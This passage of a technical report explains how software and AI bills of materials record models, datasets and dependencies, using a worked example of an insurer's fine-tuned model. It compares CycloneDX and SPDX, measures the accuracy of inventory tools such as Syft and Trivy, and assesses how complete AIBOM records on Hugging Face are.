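The list also has no "trained on" relationship. The agencies ask whether a dataset was used for training or evaluation, but not for which model. The answer is obvious for the assistant because the insurer trained only one model. A company with forty models in one system would have to record those links some other way.

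### How this adds to the general minimum elements

The G7 list supplements the general minimum elements. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026, raised the number of data fields from seven to 17. Three of the ten new fields give a component's hash, hash algorithm and licence. The other seven describe the record itself, including its generation context and the author's digital signature.

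All 17 fields have a counterpart in the G7 list, ten in the metadata cluster and seven among the elements for models. The list's other 33 elements cover such things as data flow, training methods and dataset provenance, although a few just record the name or licence of another kind of component.

The two documents differ on derivation. CISA defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another. The insurer's fine-tuned model runs without the base model's files, so an SBOM that follows this definition could leave the base model out. CISA tells SBOM authors to list copied code as if it were an included fork, but it doesn't extend this to models.

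They also differ on who counts as the producer. CISA wants a single organisation for each component, while the G7 agencies allow several for a model, because one company may have pre-trained it and another fine-tuned it. The G7 approach suits the insurer better, because under CISA's the insurer would appear solely responsible for a model that is mostly someone else's work.

CISA says that if a required field is missing, the author must state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The G7 list mentions only "unknown". The difference is useful for AI because a buyer can press a supplier to disclose information it is withholding, but not information it never had.

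### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models and data

A format specifies exactly how to write the information in a file, which neither list does. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two formats in wide use. CycloneDX 1.7 covers machine-learning models and is a formal standard, published as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields, called profiles, for AI and datasets, and has reached the ISO/IEC draft stage.

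| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card | An AI package |
| A dataset | A data component, or a short description inside the model card | A dataset package |
| Model to dataset | An entry in the model card's list of datasets | A "trainedOn" or "testedOn" relationship |
| Model to base model | An entry under "ancestors" | A "descendantOf" relationship |
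| Training settings | Custom properties with agreed names | A dedicated field for names and values |
| Training method | One of five types, such as "supervised" | Free text |

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends treating a model's whole repository as a package and shows how to list each file in it. Its example, Alibaba's Qwen-7B, includes weights in safetensors format and a Python file. Listing the files partly makes up for the G7 list's omission of file format, and it shows any code that comes with the model. Whoever writes the bill of materials can also declare that the list of files is complete.

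The guide gives two ways to describe a dataset. The model card can include just the dataset's name and a link, which suits private data. For most security purposes, the guide recommends giving the dataset its own entry, with room for its provenance and ancestry, and linking to that entry from the model card.

Some of the guide's examples contain mistakes. One lists the ancestor of a fine-tuned Llama model without its version. If the insurer copied that pattern, its record would show which base model it had used but not which release. Another gives Qwen-7B a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Both mistakes are easy to miss because software that checks only a record's structure would accept them.

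SPDX puts more of its information into relationships. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines each one so that it reads as a sentence, such as "claims model trainedOn claims dataset". The choice of relationship matters because an application can point to its model through "hasDataFile", which by definition does not imply dependency. A program that follows only "dependsOn" links would then miss the model.

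SPDX began as a way to track licences, and this still affects what it requires. SPDX's *AI* and SPDX's *Dataset*, which set the rules for the two profiles, require every model and dataset to have a declared licence and a concluded one, which is the licence the record's author believes applies. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which describes an early version, lists information about training as optional. An SPDX record can therefore contain all the required licence information but nothing about how the developer trained the model.

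The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 has 76 relationship types, up from 59, and revised AI and dataset profiles, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026). Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2026) write in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that the update will improve how SPDX records fine-tuning lineage. But SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) still listed no final release in October, and features in the candidate may change.

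### What gets lost in conversion

A supplier may send the insurer a record in one format when the insurer's tools work best with the other. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) describes the latest versions of the two formats as equivalent for managing vulnerabilities, though they use different vocabularies. A converter can therefore carry over most information about ordinary software, but it has to match the fields correctly.

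Converting records between the two standards can introduce errors, because the standards don't map directly onto each other. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found 15 tools, 18% of those it examined, that could convert, merge or compare records. Many used their own intermediate formats, which can treat different fields as equivalent and so produce inconsistent results.

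*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found three tools for which the same tool could record a project differently depending on whether it wrote SPDX or CycloneDX. One of them, gh-sbom, uses different data sources for the two formats. The consistency score between its licence information for Java projects and that of another tool, ort, was 0% in SPDX and about 31% in CycloneDX.

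These figures are for ordinary software, and the AI fields create further problems. SPDX distinguishes datasets used for training from those used for testing, while CycloneDX puts both in one list. If a converter dropped the distinction, a warning about a poisoned dataset would also flag models that developers had only tested on it.

In the other direction, the converter has to turn a short CycloneDX description of a dataset into a full SPDX package. It may lack information for some of the required fields, including the licences. Training settings should carry over if the converter recognises CycloneDX's agreed property names. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is harder to convert because it puts data sources, algorithms and fine-tuning into one block of text, which a program can't reliably sort into separate fields.

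The insurer should keep the supplier's original record and treat the converted one as a working copy.

### How a working group chose and tested the SPDX fields

Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how an open working group wrote the AI and dataset profiles. The group formed in 2021 and met online weekly. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom had attended more than six. It considered 103 fields and kept 36. It kept a field only if the field was relevant, the group had a way to represent it, and members agreed that it was necessary.

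The group tried to capture everything in early drafts, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed information, so the group cut back. For example, it created a single field for known biases instead of listing every kind of bias a model might have. It made only five fields compulsory for a model and six for a dataset. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024, after about a year of public review.

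The researchers tested the result in four ways:

- They compared it with laws and standards. It could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that they drew from two articles of the EU AI Act. The exception was the parties involved in testing.
- They took 46 requirements from eight studies of how organisations might use such records, and found a suitable field for every one.
- They interviewed ten practitioners without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group had left for a later version.
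- A team at a multinational software company compared the fields with the company's ethics and legal checklists, and found that they covered all the developers' requirements.

These are good results, but most show only that SPDX has a place for the information. It is harder to tell whether anyone can supply it. The two researchers who did the legal comparison had worked on the specification, although two colleagues reviewed their work. Some matches relied on free-text fields such as "comment", which can hold almost anything.

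The team in the company study tried to describe other organisations' models automatically, using web pages and services such as Hugging Face's, and could fill 40% of the fields. Somebody would have to research the rest or mark them unknown.

### A record for the insurer's model

The table below is a short record for the insurer's fine-tuned model, its base model and its dataset. All the names and values are invented, and real commit hashes are longer.

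| | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Fine-tuning dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | claims-model | Example-7B | claims-questions |
| Producer | The insurer; Example Lab for pre-training | Example Lab | The insurer |
| Version | 1.2 | Commit 4c1d9e2 | 3 |
| Identifier | Internal number M-014 | pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-7b@4c1d9e2 | Internal number D-031 |
| Hash | One per weights file | One per weights file | One for the dataset file |
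| Derived from | Example-7B, commit 4c1d9e2 | **Unknown** | Public dataset insurance-qa, commit 88f0b1a |
| Trained on | claims-questions, version 3 | "Web text and books"; exact datasets **unknown** | Not applicable |
| Source of the data | See claims-questions | **Unknown** | Closed claims from 2021 to 2025; original sources of the public examples **unknown** |
| Licence | Internal use, subject to the base model's terms | Apache 2.0 | Public examples CC BY 4.0; claims private |

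The insurer did the work itself, so it can fill in most of the first and third columns if somebody wrote down the dataset's version at the time. It can also compute the base model's hashes from the files it downloaded.

The unknowns all concern work that other people did. Example Lab has not stated whether it built Example-7B from an earlier model. It presumably knows which datasets it used, but the insurer wrote this record and doesn't know, so "unknown" is correct. The insurer could use "withheld" for its own information, for instance if it gave an outside auditor a copy without the details of the closed claims.

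In CycloneDX, the main part of the entry for the fine-tuned model would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "claims-model",
  "version": "1.2",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Example-7B",
        "version": "4c1d9e2",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-7b@4c1d9e2"
      }
    ]
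  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [
        { "ref": "claims-questions@3" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" entry is the "derived from" link, and the last reference points to a separate entry for the dataset. In SPDX, the same two links would be "claims-model descendantOf Example-7B" and "claims-model trainedOn claims-questions".

If a warning names Example-7B, the insurer can trace it to claims-model, and from there to the assistant. If the warning names an older model that Example Lab secretly used to build Example-7B, the search will find no match. The record lists the base model's ancestry as unknown, so the assistant could still be affected, and the insurer's staff need to ask Example Lab.

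## How software inventories are produced, and how accurate they are

The record for the insurer's model has only three entries, so someone could write it by hand. But the assistant's software may include hundreds of packages, most of them unfamiliar to the team, so the team needs a tool to list them.

Much of the research covers three free tools: Syft, from the security company Anchore; cdxgen, from the CycloneDX project; and Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026. GitHub and Microsoft also have their own tools. All five rely mainly on files that developers and package managers leave behind and do little analysis of the code itself, so the quality of the inventory depends heavily on which files a tool finds.

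### Where a tool finds packages

A manifest is the package list that developers write themselves. *Python*, a page of the documentation for the scanner Trivy, gives an example that names three packages with a range of acceptable versions for each. By default, Trivy reads only entries that specify one exact version, so it would list none of the three. With an optional setting, it assumes the lowest version in each range and would list all three, but every version would differ from the one that pip, Python's standard package manager, installed.

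| Package | Version the manifest accepts | Trivy's default | Trivy assuming the lowest version | Version pip installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boto3 | 1.24.60 or a later 1.24 release | Not listed | 1.24.60 | 1.24.96 |
| click | 8.0 or later | Not listed | 8.0 | 8.1.7 |
| json-fix | Any 0.5 release | Not listed | 0.5.0 | 0.5.2 |

After installation there were 11 packages, eight of which were not listed in the manifest. Six of the eight came in through boto3, which connects programs to Amazon's cloud services. The other two, setuptools and wheel, are tools for building packages. A tool that reads only the manifest misses all eight.

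A lock file solves this problem. Package managers such as Poetry and uv write one when they choose versions. With pip, the developers can run "pip freeze", which lists every package in the current environment with its exact version. Trivy can read all 11 packages from that list.

A lock file still misses anything that arrived by another route, such as code that a developer copied into the project. It also goes out of date if somebody edits the manifest without regenerating the lock file. A frozen list can include packages the project doesn't need, because it covers whatever is installed. In another of Trivy's examples, the frozen list for a project that needs only the requests package also contains PyJWT. The page presents PyJWT as a transitive dependency of requests, but requests doesn't require it.

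The tool can scan a container image without the developers' lists, by searching for the metadata file that pip installs with each Python package and for the operating system's package database. Anchore gives Syft different default detectors for images and source directories, so scans of the insurer's image and source code can produce different lists. The image scan reflects what the insurer will run, but it misses packages that the team used only in training and files that somebody copied in without their metadata.

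A tool on a running server can list the packages installed there or record which ones a program loads. This catches packages that somebody added after the image was built. But a list of loaded packages leaves out any the program hasn't needed yet, such as one the assistant uses only when a claims handler uploads a scanned letter. The insurer would also have to check every server, because their packages may differ.

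### How well the tools do on Python

Most AI code is in Python, which software inventory tools handle badly. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested Syft, Trivy, and GitHub's and Microsoft's tools on 10,000 popular open-source projects in ten languages. To measure accuracy in Python, they picked 200 projects at random, installed each one's dependencies in a clean environment with pip, and recorded the installed packages. They compared each tool's list with this record. The figures below are averages across projects.

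| Tool | Installed packages that it listed (coverage) | Listed packages that pip had installed | Correctly listed packages with the right version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

Even the best tool missed a third of the packages. The insurer needs the right version as well as the right name, and multiplying coverage by version accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a list would have both. The estimate is about 46% of packages for Microsoft's tool, 12% for GitHub's, 11% for Syft and 9% for Trivy.

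The test is harsh. If a manifest accepts any version from 8.0 up, pip installs the newest suitable release available that day, and a tool that reported the range instead of that release got no credit. Some of the apparently false entries may be real, because a Python repository can contain optional features or JavaScript code that the test didn't install. A security team using these lists would still have to separate the true entries from the false ones.

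Bhuiyan and colleagues also examined 9,575 Python entries for which GitHub's tool gave no version. In 62% of cases, developers had listed the package in requirements.txt, the usual manifest file, without specifying a version. In the other 38%, the package wasn't in that file. The researchers mostly blame loose habits among Python developers, but GitHub's tool makes the problem worse by omitting everything beneath a package that has no version. Every transitive package the tool lists has a version, but many transitive packages are missing from the list.

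*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* tested six inventory tools on 3,287 projects in Python, Java, C and C++. To measure accuracy, the researchers made their own list of dependencies for 100 of the Python projects by reading manifests and import statements, and two of them checked every entry. They found 660 packages, 74.4% of which had no stated version. GitHub's tool had the best coverage, at 58.5%, but that figure is based on only 36 of the 100 projects. Coverage was 43.0% for cdxgen, 24.4% for Microsoft's tool and 12.4% for Syft.

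Microsoft's tool came first in one study and a distant third in the other. Differences between the two reference lists probably explain much of the gap. The hand-checked list averages fewer than seven packages per project, so it can't include many transitive dependencies, while the frozen lists include everything pip installed.

The studies also scored missing versions differently. Where the developers gave no version, the hand-checked study counted a tool as right only if it left the field blank, while Bhuiyan and colleagues required the version that pip installed. Microsoft's tool, which fills in a version for almost every package, scored 69.8% under one rule and 11.1% under the other. A blank matches what the developers wrote, but the insurer needs the installed version to find out whether it is affected.

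The tools also disagree. In the six-tool study, the average pair agreed on only 10.09% of Python packages in October 2024, and on 8.42% with the newer versions of October 2025. These averages are low partly because two entries matched only if they had the same name and a close enough version or identifier, and partly because one tool, ScanCode, found none of the packages on the hand-checked list. But based on the study's figures for each pair, matching on names alone and leaving out ScanCode would raise the 2024 average only to about 20%.

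Updating a tool can also change the list it produces. On average, the 2025 version of a tool agreed with its 2024 version on only 47% of Python packages. Some of the disagreement may come from new package releases, since some tools look up versions online. The insurer should record which version of a tool produced each list. Otherwise, after an update, it may spend days investigating changes that were never made to the assistant.

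### Development packages and empty lists

The tools do better in some other languages. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran Syft, Trivy and cdxgen on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They generated a fresh lock file for each project, because the developers' own might be missing or out of date, then measured how many of the packages in that file each tool listed.

| Tool | JavaScript coverage | Rust coverage |
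|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues also found low figures for JavaScript. They checked projects against lock files and got 40.0% for Syft and 26.5% for Trivy.

Much of the shortfall is deliberate. JavaScript developers label packages as development packages if they need them to write, test or build the program but don't intend to ship them. Syft and Trivy leave these packages out of their inventories of npm projects by default, and Anchore's *JavaScript* describes the Syft setting that includes them. Syft covered only 31% of the packages in one npm project because it listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages.

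Prado and colleagues attribute both tools' low coverage of JavaScript to this exclusion. Syft found every production package in the three projects they describe in detail. Development packages therefore probably account for most of the 56% that Syft missed, though three projects are too few to establish the share for the whole collection.

Neither tool applies the exclusion consistently. Syft excludes development packages in npm projects but included them in the projects that used two other package managers, Yarn and pnpm. A team that moved from npm to Yarn could see its list more than double without adding a package. In Yarn projects, Trivy sometimes removes a development package but keeps a package it depends on, which then appears as if the developers had chosen it directly. That bug adds entries, so it can't be the cause of the low coverage.

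Whether to leave out development packages depends on what the list is for. They add irrelevant entries if the insurer wants to know which flaws are in its finished product, but they matter a great deal in an attack like the one in March, when a compromised tool on a build server exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

The labels can also be wrong. *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) examined 237 dependencies that JavaScript projects had shipped to users and found that developers had labelled 28.2% of them as development packages. The sample is small, but it shows that a tool that relies on these labels can leave shipped code out of an inventory.

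The same problem can arise in Python, because Trivy skips development packages in Poetry and uv lock files by default. The insurer's team might reasonably classify PyTorch as a development package if it uses PyTorch only for training. Trivy's default inventory would then omit the package that determines whether a malicious model file can run code on the training server.

Leaving out the lock file causes a worse failure. When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists for both JavaScript and Rust, with no error or warning. For JavaScript, cdxgen tried to install the project and list what was installed, which usually worked. For Rust, it read only the manifest, and its coverage fell to 3.2%.

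If the insurer searched an empty list for a poisoned package, it would find no match and might conclude that it was safe. A simple check would prevent this by stopping the build whenever the list is empty or much shorter than the previous one.

### What a lock file fixes

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) argues that poor input causes most of these disagreements. It covers 2,414 Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects that used strict package managers, meaning ones that can write a lock file. When Syft and Trivy read the projects' lock files, their lists were identical for every project and matched the lock files completely.

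The lock file was both the tools' input and the reference for checking their output, so the test shows that the tools can copy a lock file correctly, but not that the lock file matches what is running. The Python sample was also small, with 65 lock files containing 1,997 packages, compared with 1,013 lock files containing 237,576 packages for Rust.

Only 23 of the 243 Python projects came with a Poetry lock file, and Poetry could generate one for 42 of the other 220, or 19.1%. In Rust, the success rate was 96.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to Python's many incompatible build systems, and suggest that tools such as uv or pip-tools could handle many of the projects where Poetry failed.

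The study's results for Rust also conflict with those of Prado and colleagues, who measured Trivy's coverage at 83.85% instead of 100%. The two teams used different projects and different versions of Trivy (0.66.0 and 0.68.2), and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Tools change quickly. Zhou and colleagues got empty lists when they ran Syft and Trivy on npm's lock files, while the slightly later versions in the other study produced partial lists.

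Syft and Trivy found about a third of the packages in ordinary Python projects, but every package in a Poetry lock file. For the insurer, the most useful step is probably to keep a lock file, install only from it, and scan it at every build. That would fill in most of the missing versions and transitive packages. Scanning the finished image as well would reveal packages installed without the lock file.

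### What clearer standards would have to settle

Even with better habits, people would still have to decide which packages belong on the list. CISA defines a dependency as something "necessary for the operation" of another component, which suggests leaving out development packages. Prado and colleagues want separate records for development and deployment, and a standard label showing each package's role. Labeling packages is safer than leaving them out, because a reader can filter out irrelevant entries but can't recover ones that a tool omitted.

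Tools can also record the same package under different names or versions. One JavaScript project used a modified copy of a package called hexo-generator-alias, taken from GitHub. Three tools found the right package, but cdxgen recorded its version as the commit hash, Syft as the download address, and Trivy as 0.1.3. A search for version 0.1.3 would find it only in Trivy's list. Developers can also install a package under an alias. One project installed @hot-loader/react-dom under the name react-dom, which belongs to a different package. Syft recorded the real name, while Trivy and cdxgen recorded the alias, so a warning about either package could lead to the wrong conclusion.

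A list should also show how a tool found each package. To find code that developers copied in by hand, cdxgen guesses some packages from file names. It gives these guesses a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lock file. Some guesses are nonsense, such as a package called "for" with the version "license". Readers can use the scores to discount such guesses, but the scores are cdxgen's own convention. Prado and colleagues argue that every tool should record this information in the same way.

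Standards require some information that the tools don't provide. The supplier's name has been one of the seven US minimum fields since 2021, yet none of the 10,000 records from GitHub's tool included it for any package. Syft, Trivy and cdxgen also left it blank throughout the JavaScript and Rust study.

In the six-tool study, Microsoft's tool filled in the supplier for 62% of Python packages but matched the hand-checked list only 9.7% of the time. A buyer who checks only whether the fields are filled in would prefer Microsoft's record, although most of its supplier names may be wrong.

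Other errors are bugs that the tools' developers can fix on their own. For example, the version of cdxgen that Prado and colleagues tested skipped any lock file in a folder called "examples". That rule and a few similar ones accounted for every Rust package it missed.

### GPU libraries, notebooks and packages installed at run time

These accuracy figures don't cover some of the software that AI teams use most. The six-tool study left notebooks out of its hand-checked list and did not scan container images, and Prado and colleagues excluded packages that programs install while running.

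AI programs rely on compiled libraries to run calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Some of these libraries are separate Python packages, which a scanner can find by their metadata. Others are bundled inside a larger package, and a tool that reads only that package's metadata will not list them. The driver that controls the GPU is usually on the host server, outside the container image, so even a perfect scan of the image would miss it.

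Compiled code may be especially difficult for these tools. In the six-tool study, the package lists from any two tools overlapped by only 7.84% on average for C and C++ projects, even less than for Python. Most GPU libraries are written in these languages, which have no standard package manager to record dependencies. The study scanned source code, so its figure is only weak evidence of how the tools would perform on compiled libraries.

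Many data scientists prepare data and train models in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. A notebook can contain a command that installs a package without adding it to any manifest or lock file. A tool could read the notebook's import statements instead, but these don't give versions, and the names may differ from those in the registry. For example, programs import the image-processing package opencv-python as "cv2". If the insurer's team trains its model in a notebook, it should freeze the environment immediately after training and keep the result with the weights.

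Starting a program can also install new packages, which is how the malicious LiteLLM reached the FutureSearch engineer's laptop in March. A scan of the whole laptop could have found it, but only if run after his code editor started the MCP server.

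## How models and datasets are recorded, and what is missing

Fine-tuning does not produce a file like the ones package scanners read, so the names of the base model and dataset have to come from another source.

| Method | Source of the information | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's public page | Model card, structured fields and configuration files | Private models, and anything the publisher left out |
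| Collecting from training software | Logged settings, results and files, plus the training code | Runs that nobody logged, and the history of the base model |
| Asking the supplier | The supplier's own records and staff | Anything the supplier withholds, never knew or gets wrong |

### Reading a public model page

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository with its weights, configuration files and usually a model card. The card starts with a block of structured fields, such as licence, datasets and base model, followed by free text. OWASP, a software security non-profit, offers a free generator that turns this material into a CycloneDX record.

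D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) describe a similar tool, ALOHA. Given a model's name, it requests the structured fields and model card from Hugging Face and copies each item into the matching CycloneDX field. If the publisher named any datasets, ALOHA also fetches their pages and gives each dataset its own entry.

The free text causes more trouble because publishers choose their own headings. Hugging Face's template has a section called "Uses", but among the 10,000 most downloaded models, that heading appeared 699 times and "Usage" appeared 1,189 times. The researchers matched each of the common variants to a section of the template by hand.

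ALOHA was tested on 312 models picked at random from those with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It filled 61% of the 12 fields checked, including the licence for 91% of models and the datasets for 28%. A manual reading of the model cards showed why the other fields were empty. In 77.6% of cases, the information wasn't in the card. In 21.6%, it was in a section where the tool didn't look, and in 0.8%, the publisher had restricted access to the card.

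A model or dataset can have a description even when its description field is empty. ALOHA found descriptions for 43% of the models, but including those the researchers found elsewhere in the cards raises the figure to 82%. For datasets, the figure rises in the same way from 28% to 38%.

The insurer could use either tool on Example-7B. Neither would help with claims-model, which has no public page.

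### Collecting records from training software

Many teams train models with experiment-tracking software, which logs the settings, results and files of each run. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns the logs of one such program, MLflow, into an SPDX record. The tool has separate collectors for MLflow, GitHub, Hugging Face and the dataset site Kaggle. For each field, it runs a list of collectors in order of priority until one finds a value. For descriptive fields such as limitations, a language model writes a summary from the training code and documentation.

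The researchers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects. Of the 124 fields it filled, they rated 59% perfect and 32% good, meaning that only minor details were missing. Settings and measurements copied from MLflow were consistently perfect. The language model did worse, sometimes inventing information and losing context in long files, which it had to read in pieces. Limitations were especially hard to document because they often depend on knowledge that isn't in the code.

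These results probably overstate how well the method works in practice. The researchers themselves added MLflow to the eight projects' training scripts, so every run they wanted to document had a log. At the insurer, someone may have trained the model in a notebook and logged nothing.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes small monitoring programs that run inside a job and record each package and model as the job loads it. The main test used one workflow, a model for predicting cancer outcomes, in a simulated research environment. It shows that the approach can work, but not how well it would work in a company's messier systems.

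Whatever tool the insurer uses has to be running during training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a developer who has lost the build log can in principle repeat the build and get another. Training involves randomness, so repeating it may give different weights, and the new log would not record how the original weights were produced.

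### Asking the supplier

To fill in the unknowns about Example-7B and the hosted models, the insurer has to ask the companies that made them.

A company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a model is in the same position. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes how such a company can often reach the fine-tuned model only through an interface on the vendor's servers. The company can't watch the training, and it can't easily tell whether the vendor used the agreed base model or whether later updates still descend from it.

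An insurer that asks a supplier for the repository name and commit of the model it started from can later match the answer against a warning. Asking only "Which model did you start from?" may get the answer "a Llama model", which covers hundreds of possibilities.

### Following data from its source to the model

To trace a bad example from its source through claims-questions to claims-model, the insurer needs a record of each step:

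1. The team exports the closed claims and saves a hash of the file.
2. A script removes names and addresses. The team saves the script's version and a hash of the output.
3. A second script adds the public examples from insurance-qa, at commit 88f0b1a, to produce version 3 of claims-questions.
4. The team trains the model. The log for that run gives the dataset's hash, the base model's commit and the settings.
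5. The team saves the new weights, with their hash and the number of the run.

Common tools can do most of this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), many companies combine MLflow with DVC, a program that tracks versions of large data files. DVC stores each file under a hash of its contents and keeps the hash alongside the code, so one commit identifies the exact bytes of every input. MLflow records the training run and the resulting model.

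If researchers find planted examples in insurance-qa, the insurer can start at commit 88f0b1a and follow the links to version 3, then to the run, then to claims-model. The web standard PROV gives different tools the same vocabulary for these links. In PROV, the run "used" the dataset, and the model "wasGeneratedBy" the run.

The record of step 2 is the easiest to lose, because people often clean data by typing a few commands, checking the result and typing a few more, without saving them as a script. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that such changes often go unrecorded, and proposes saving every command along with its output.

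Even a complete set of links has limited detail. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) notes that many systems record which datasets went into a step and what the step did, but not what happened to each row. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) reports that existing systems also show little about how individual examples were used in training. The insurer can therefore find every model it trained on a poisoned dataset, but cannot tell whether the poisoned examples changed any of them.

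### Mixing, filtering and synthetic data

Once two datasets, such as public examples and closed claims, are merged into one file, nobody can tell where a suspicious row came from unless each row has a source label. Adding the label takes one extra column during the merge but may be impossible later.

Filtering a dataset changes its hash. If the team drops 50 duplicate rows from insurance-qa, a search for the original file's hash will no longer find the dataset, although it may still contain every poisoned example. Conversely, if the filter removed all the poisoned rows, the recorded link will flag a model that was never trained on them.

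Synthetic data, which a model writes, is even harder to trace because it may share no wording with its source. In that case, the only evidence of the connection is a link that somebody recorded. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data from private records, describes two problems that follow when the link is missing. A team may train on both the real records and the synthetic copies, which gives those records too much weight. Or it may train on the copies and test on the originals, which makes the model look better than it is. The insurer would make the second mistake if it generated training questions from its 2024 claims and then tested the assistant on those claims.

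Public datasets also have complicated histories. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular datasets for fine-tuning and similar training. Their system used language models to identify each dataset's sources from its page, code and papers, then did the same for those sources. People reviewed the links in which the models had low confidence. Tracing the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

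The dataset open-instruct-v1 included both a smaller collection and a larger one that already contained it, so 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, because its creators had used two other datasets that included much of the test.

Those test questions were there by accident, but deliberately planted examples could spread the same way. To notice the problem, the creators of Caco-1.3M would have had to look one level further back, and its users two levels. Li and colleagues could trace the questions because the creators of each dataset in the chain had named their sources. The tracing system can't recover a source that a creator leaves out.

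### A measurement of 97,940 models

The largest test of these records covers Hugging Face. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected details of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's generator on each and recorded the completeness score it gave. Completeness here means the share of expected fields that are filled in, whether or not their contents are true.

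The generator sorts the fields into five categories, each worth a fixed number of points, and applies this formula:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields counted) × points available

final score = sum of the five category scores × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 if no penalty applies. The score falls by 10% if two or three fields that the generator treats as critical are missing, and by 20% if four or more are. It falls by 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing. A record can receive the 5% penalty as well as one of the others.

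The mean score was 54.31 out of 100. The category averages show where it comes from:

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

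A 5% penalty reduces 57.00 to 54.15, very close to the reported mean, so most records probably received that penalty and no other. The 269 records with the top score of 68.7 must not have received it, because the most that nearly any record scored in each category adds up to 70.1, and a 5% penalty would reduce that to 66.6.

Individual fields vary much more than the overall score:

| Field | Records with it filled | Share |
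|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.22% |

Almost every record had some text in the description field, but the researchers found that only 211 had more than a placeholder.

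Their list of fields has no entry for the base model or a hash of the weights, so a record's score could improve considerably without either. Both are among the first things the insurer would need if someone found a backdoor in Example-7B.

### What a score of 54 means

A record gets 20 of the 100 points for four required fields that describe the record itself, such as its format and serial number. The generator fills these in without using anything the publisher wrote, so a score of 54 does not mean "about half documented".

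The other categories also have minimums. The lowest results in each category add up to 49.1, and a 5% penalty reduces that to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. So a model whose publisher provides almost nothing scores 46.6, and the average model scores less than eight points more. Comparing two models' scores may still be useful, but a score by itself is a poor measure of how well a publisher has documented a model.

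Several fields are empty in all 97,940 records, including intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics and training information. Either no publisher supplied this information, or the generator failed to pick it up.

The generator almost certainly missed intended uses that were documented. D'Avino and colleagues' tool found them for 25% of its 312 models, and 587 of the 10,000 most downloaded models had the heading "intended uses & limitations". The generator seems to have missed descriptions too, since ALOHA found them for 43% of its sample. ALOHA's models were more popular, and so probably better documented, but that can't plausibly explain a drop from 43% to 0.22%.

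Every record scores either 71.5% or 85.5% in the basic facts category, depending on whether it has a licence. These scores are close to five-sevenths and six-sevenths, so the generator seems to count a seventh field that no record fills.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) reports that the project was still working on its field checks, scoring and extraction in December 2025. A later version could raise the average even if no publisher changed its documentation.

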